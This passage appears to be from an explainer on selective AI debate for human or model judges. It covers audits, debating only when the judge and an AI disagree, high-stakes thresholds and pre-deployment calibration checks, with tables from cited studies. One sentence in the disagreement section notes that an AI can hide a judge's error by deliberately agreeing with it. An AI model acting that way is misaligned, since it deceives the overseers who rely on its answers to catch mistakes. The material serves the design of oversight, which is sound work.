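The reversals are more useful as a reason to recheck an answer. About one in 12 would point to a real error, compared with one in 20 confident answers overall. This is a modest improvement, and someone with a reliable way to check the answer must still review each case. If available, such a reviewer would find about 3 errors instead of 0.7 by checking all 60 audited answers directly.

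Audits are better at measuring how common confident errors are. If a reviewer finds no errors in 60 randomly chosen answers, the true rate could still be as high as 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 answers without an error. Audits can therefore reveal a judge's common misconceptions, but they will usually miss a rare error, even a serious one. None of the studies of selective debate described here tested random audits.

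### Disagreement between the judge and the AI

Another option is to have the AI answer separately and hold a debate only when its answer differs from the judge's. This can expose a confident error if the AI doesn't share it. Suppose the AI is right 84% of the time, its errors are independent of the judge's, and the loss and gain rates stay as before. The example then gives:

| When to hold a debate | Debates | Right answers |
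|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 790 |
| Always | 1,000 | 732 |
| When the judge is unsure | 400 | 802 |
| When the judge and the AI disagree | 303 | 814 |
| When the judge is unsure and they disagree | 186 | 821 |

Debating every disagreement covers 25 of the judge's 30 confident errors and corrects about 6 of them. It also covers 91 confident correct answers and turns about 12 of them into errors. Combining both signals gives the highest accuracy but again leaves confident errors undebated.

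The assumption of independent errors is optimistic, since questions that are hard for the judge are probably hard for the AI too. If the AI is right on only 60% of the unsure questions, the combined rule gets about 803 right with 196 debates, which matches debating all 400 with about half as many debates. Taking the AI's answer on every unsure question would beat all the debate policies in the table if the AI were 84% accurate there, but nobody would be checking the AI.

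Some evidence comes from Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, although they used disagreement between two debating models and had no separate judge. Each model answered, read the other's reasoning once and answered again. They tested six pairs of open models on each of five tasks. The table shows the average change in weighted F1, in percentage points, compared with the better model alone:

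| Task | Debate on everything | Debate only on disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ) | −4.82 | −0.16 |
| Detecting a writer's stance (VAST) | −6.02 | −2.21 |
| Detecting a writer's stance (EZStance) | −8.20 | −0.64 |
| Detecting hate speech (HatEval) | −3.25 | +4.81 |
| College exam questions (MMLU) | +4.37 | +3.14 |

Limiting debate to disagreements removed most of the loss on three tasks, turned a loss into a gain on the fourth, and reduced the gain on the fifth by about a quarter. Even so, it did no better than a single model on three of the five tasks. The models were prompted to collaborate, so the results may differ when each side tries to win.

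Elahi and colleagues also tried replacing a model's old answer with its new one only if the exchange had raised the model's confidence enough. They then combined the two models' confidence scores to choose a final answer. When confidence was based on word probabilities, this method either beat the better single model or came within 0.3 points of it on all five tasks. An operator able to debate every question could use a similar check afterwards, which would at least give confident errors a chance of being corrected.

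Disagreement can't reveal an error that the judge and the AI share. An AI can also hide the judge's error by deliberately agreeing with it. The operator should therefore get the second answer from a different model that isn't shown the judge's answer, preferably one from another developer.

### High-stakes questions

High stakes alone do not justify always debating a question. If all mistakes on a question are ten times as harmful, losing a right answer to debate is also ten times as harmful. This makes the cost of running the debate less important, but it does not change the break-even accuracy. A judge who is 95% accurate on dangerous questions and loses right answers at Claude's rate should not hear debates about them.

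The case for help is stronger when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. With Claude's consultancy rates, a judge who is 95% confident in accepting an answer should get help if accepting a wrong answer is more than about 11 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That could be true when the judge is approving an action that can't be undone and a rejection only causes a delay. The operator can make rejection less harmful by treating it as a referral to an expert. Help can then stop a confident acceptance, but it can't turn a rejection into an approval.

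This is the best of the three replies because it sends confident errors to debate without assuming that debate makes the judge more accurate on average. It still requires someone to recognise which questions are dangerous, and experts with time for the false alarms. At Claude's loss rate, about one in seven correct acceptances would go to an expert. No study described here has tested this approach with debate.

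### An audit before deployment

Before using selective debate, the operator needs a sample of the intended questions with reliable answers. The judge answers each question alone and rates its confidence, then answers again after a debate. The judge should see debates even on questions where it is confident, because otherwise the operator can't tell how skipping those debates would affect accuracy.

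The sample can be smaller in some bands than in others. At the rates in the 1,000-question example, about 80 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting the harm in the sure group, where debate lowers accuracy by almost 12 points. Detecting the three-point gain in the unsure group would take about 1,500 questions. An operator with a few hundred labelled questions can therefore often find out where debate lowers accuracy, but usually can't prove that it helps elsewhere. If the result in the unsure group is unclear and each debate is expensive, the sensible default is to let the judge answer those questions without debate.

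The operator should calculate the judge's accuracy when answering alone, the loss rate and the gain rate for each band of confidence. Repeating this by topic helps, because a judge can be well calibrated on average and still be confidently wrong about one subject. The operator should choose the threshold on one part of the sample and test it on the rest. The final test should compare selective debate with the judge alone, with debate on everything, and with debate on the same number of randomly chosen questions. If random selection does as well, the confidence scores are not helping to choose the questions.

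Operators also need to check the critic's accuracy in each band. Elasky and colleagues found gains only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and a critic that is better overall can still be worse in some bands. The fact-checking AI was 7 points more accurate than people across all sentences but 11 points less accurate on the ones it was unsure about. An operator who sends only the hardest questions to debate may be choosing those where the critic has no advantage.

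The threshold will not stay right indefinitely. Help that was useful to new raters at Google DeepMind stopped helping once they had experience. A new judge, debater or prompt is an obvious reason to repeat the audit. Between audits, the operator should keep a small stream of labelled questions and watch for these signs:

- The judge's accuracy alone has risen or fallen in a band near the threshold.
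- Confident answers are wrong more often than their calibrated confidence implies.
- A smaller share of changed verdicts are corrections.
- The share of questions going to debate has jumped. In the test by Baba and Chudziak, moving the threshold from 0.70 to 0.75 raised it from 14% to 48%, so a slight shift in how a model reports confidence could have the same effect.
- The judge and the AI agree more often, but their accuracy has not improved.
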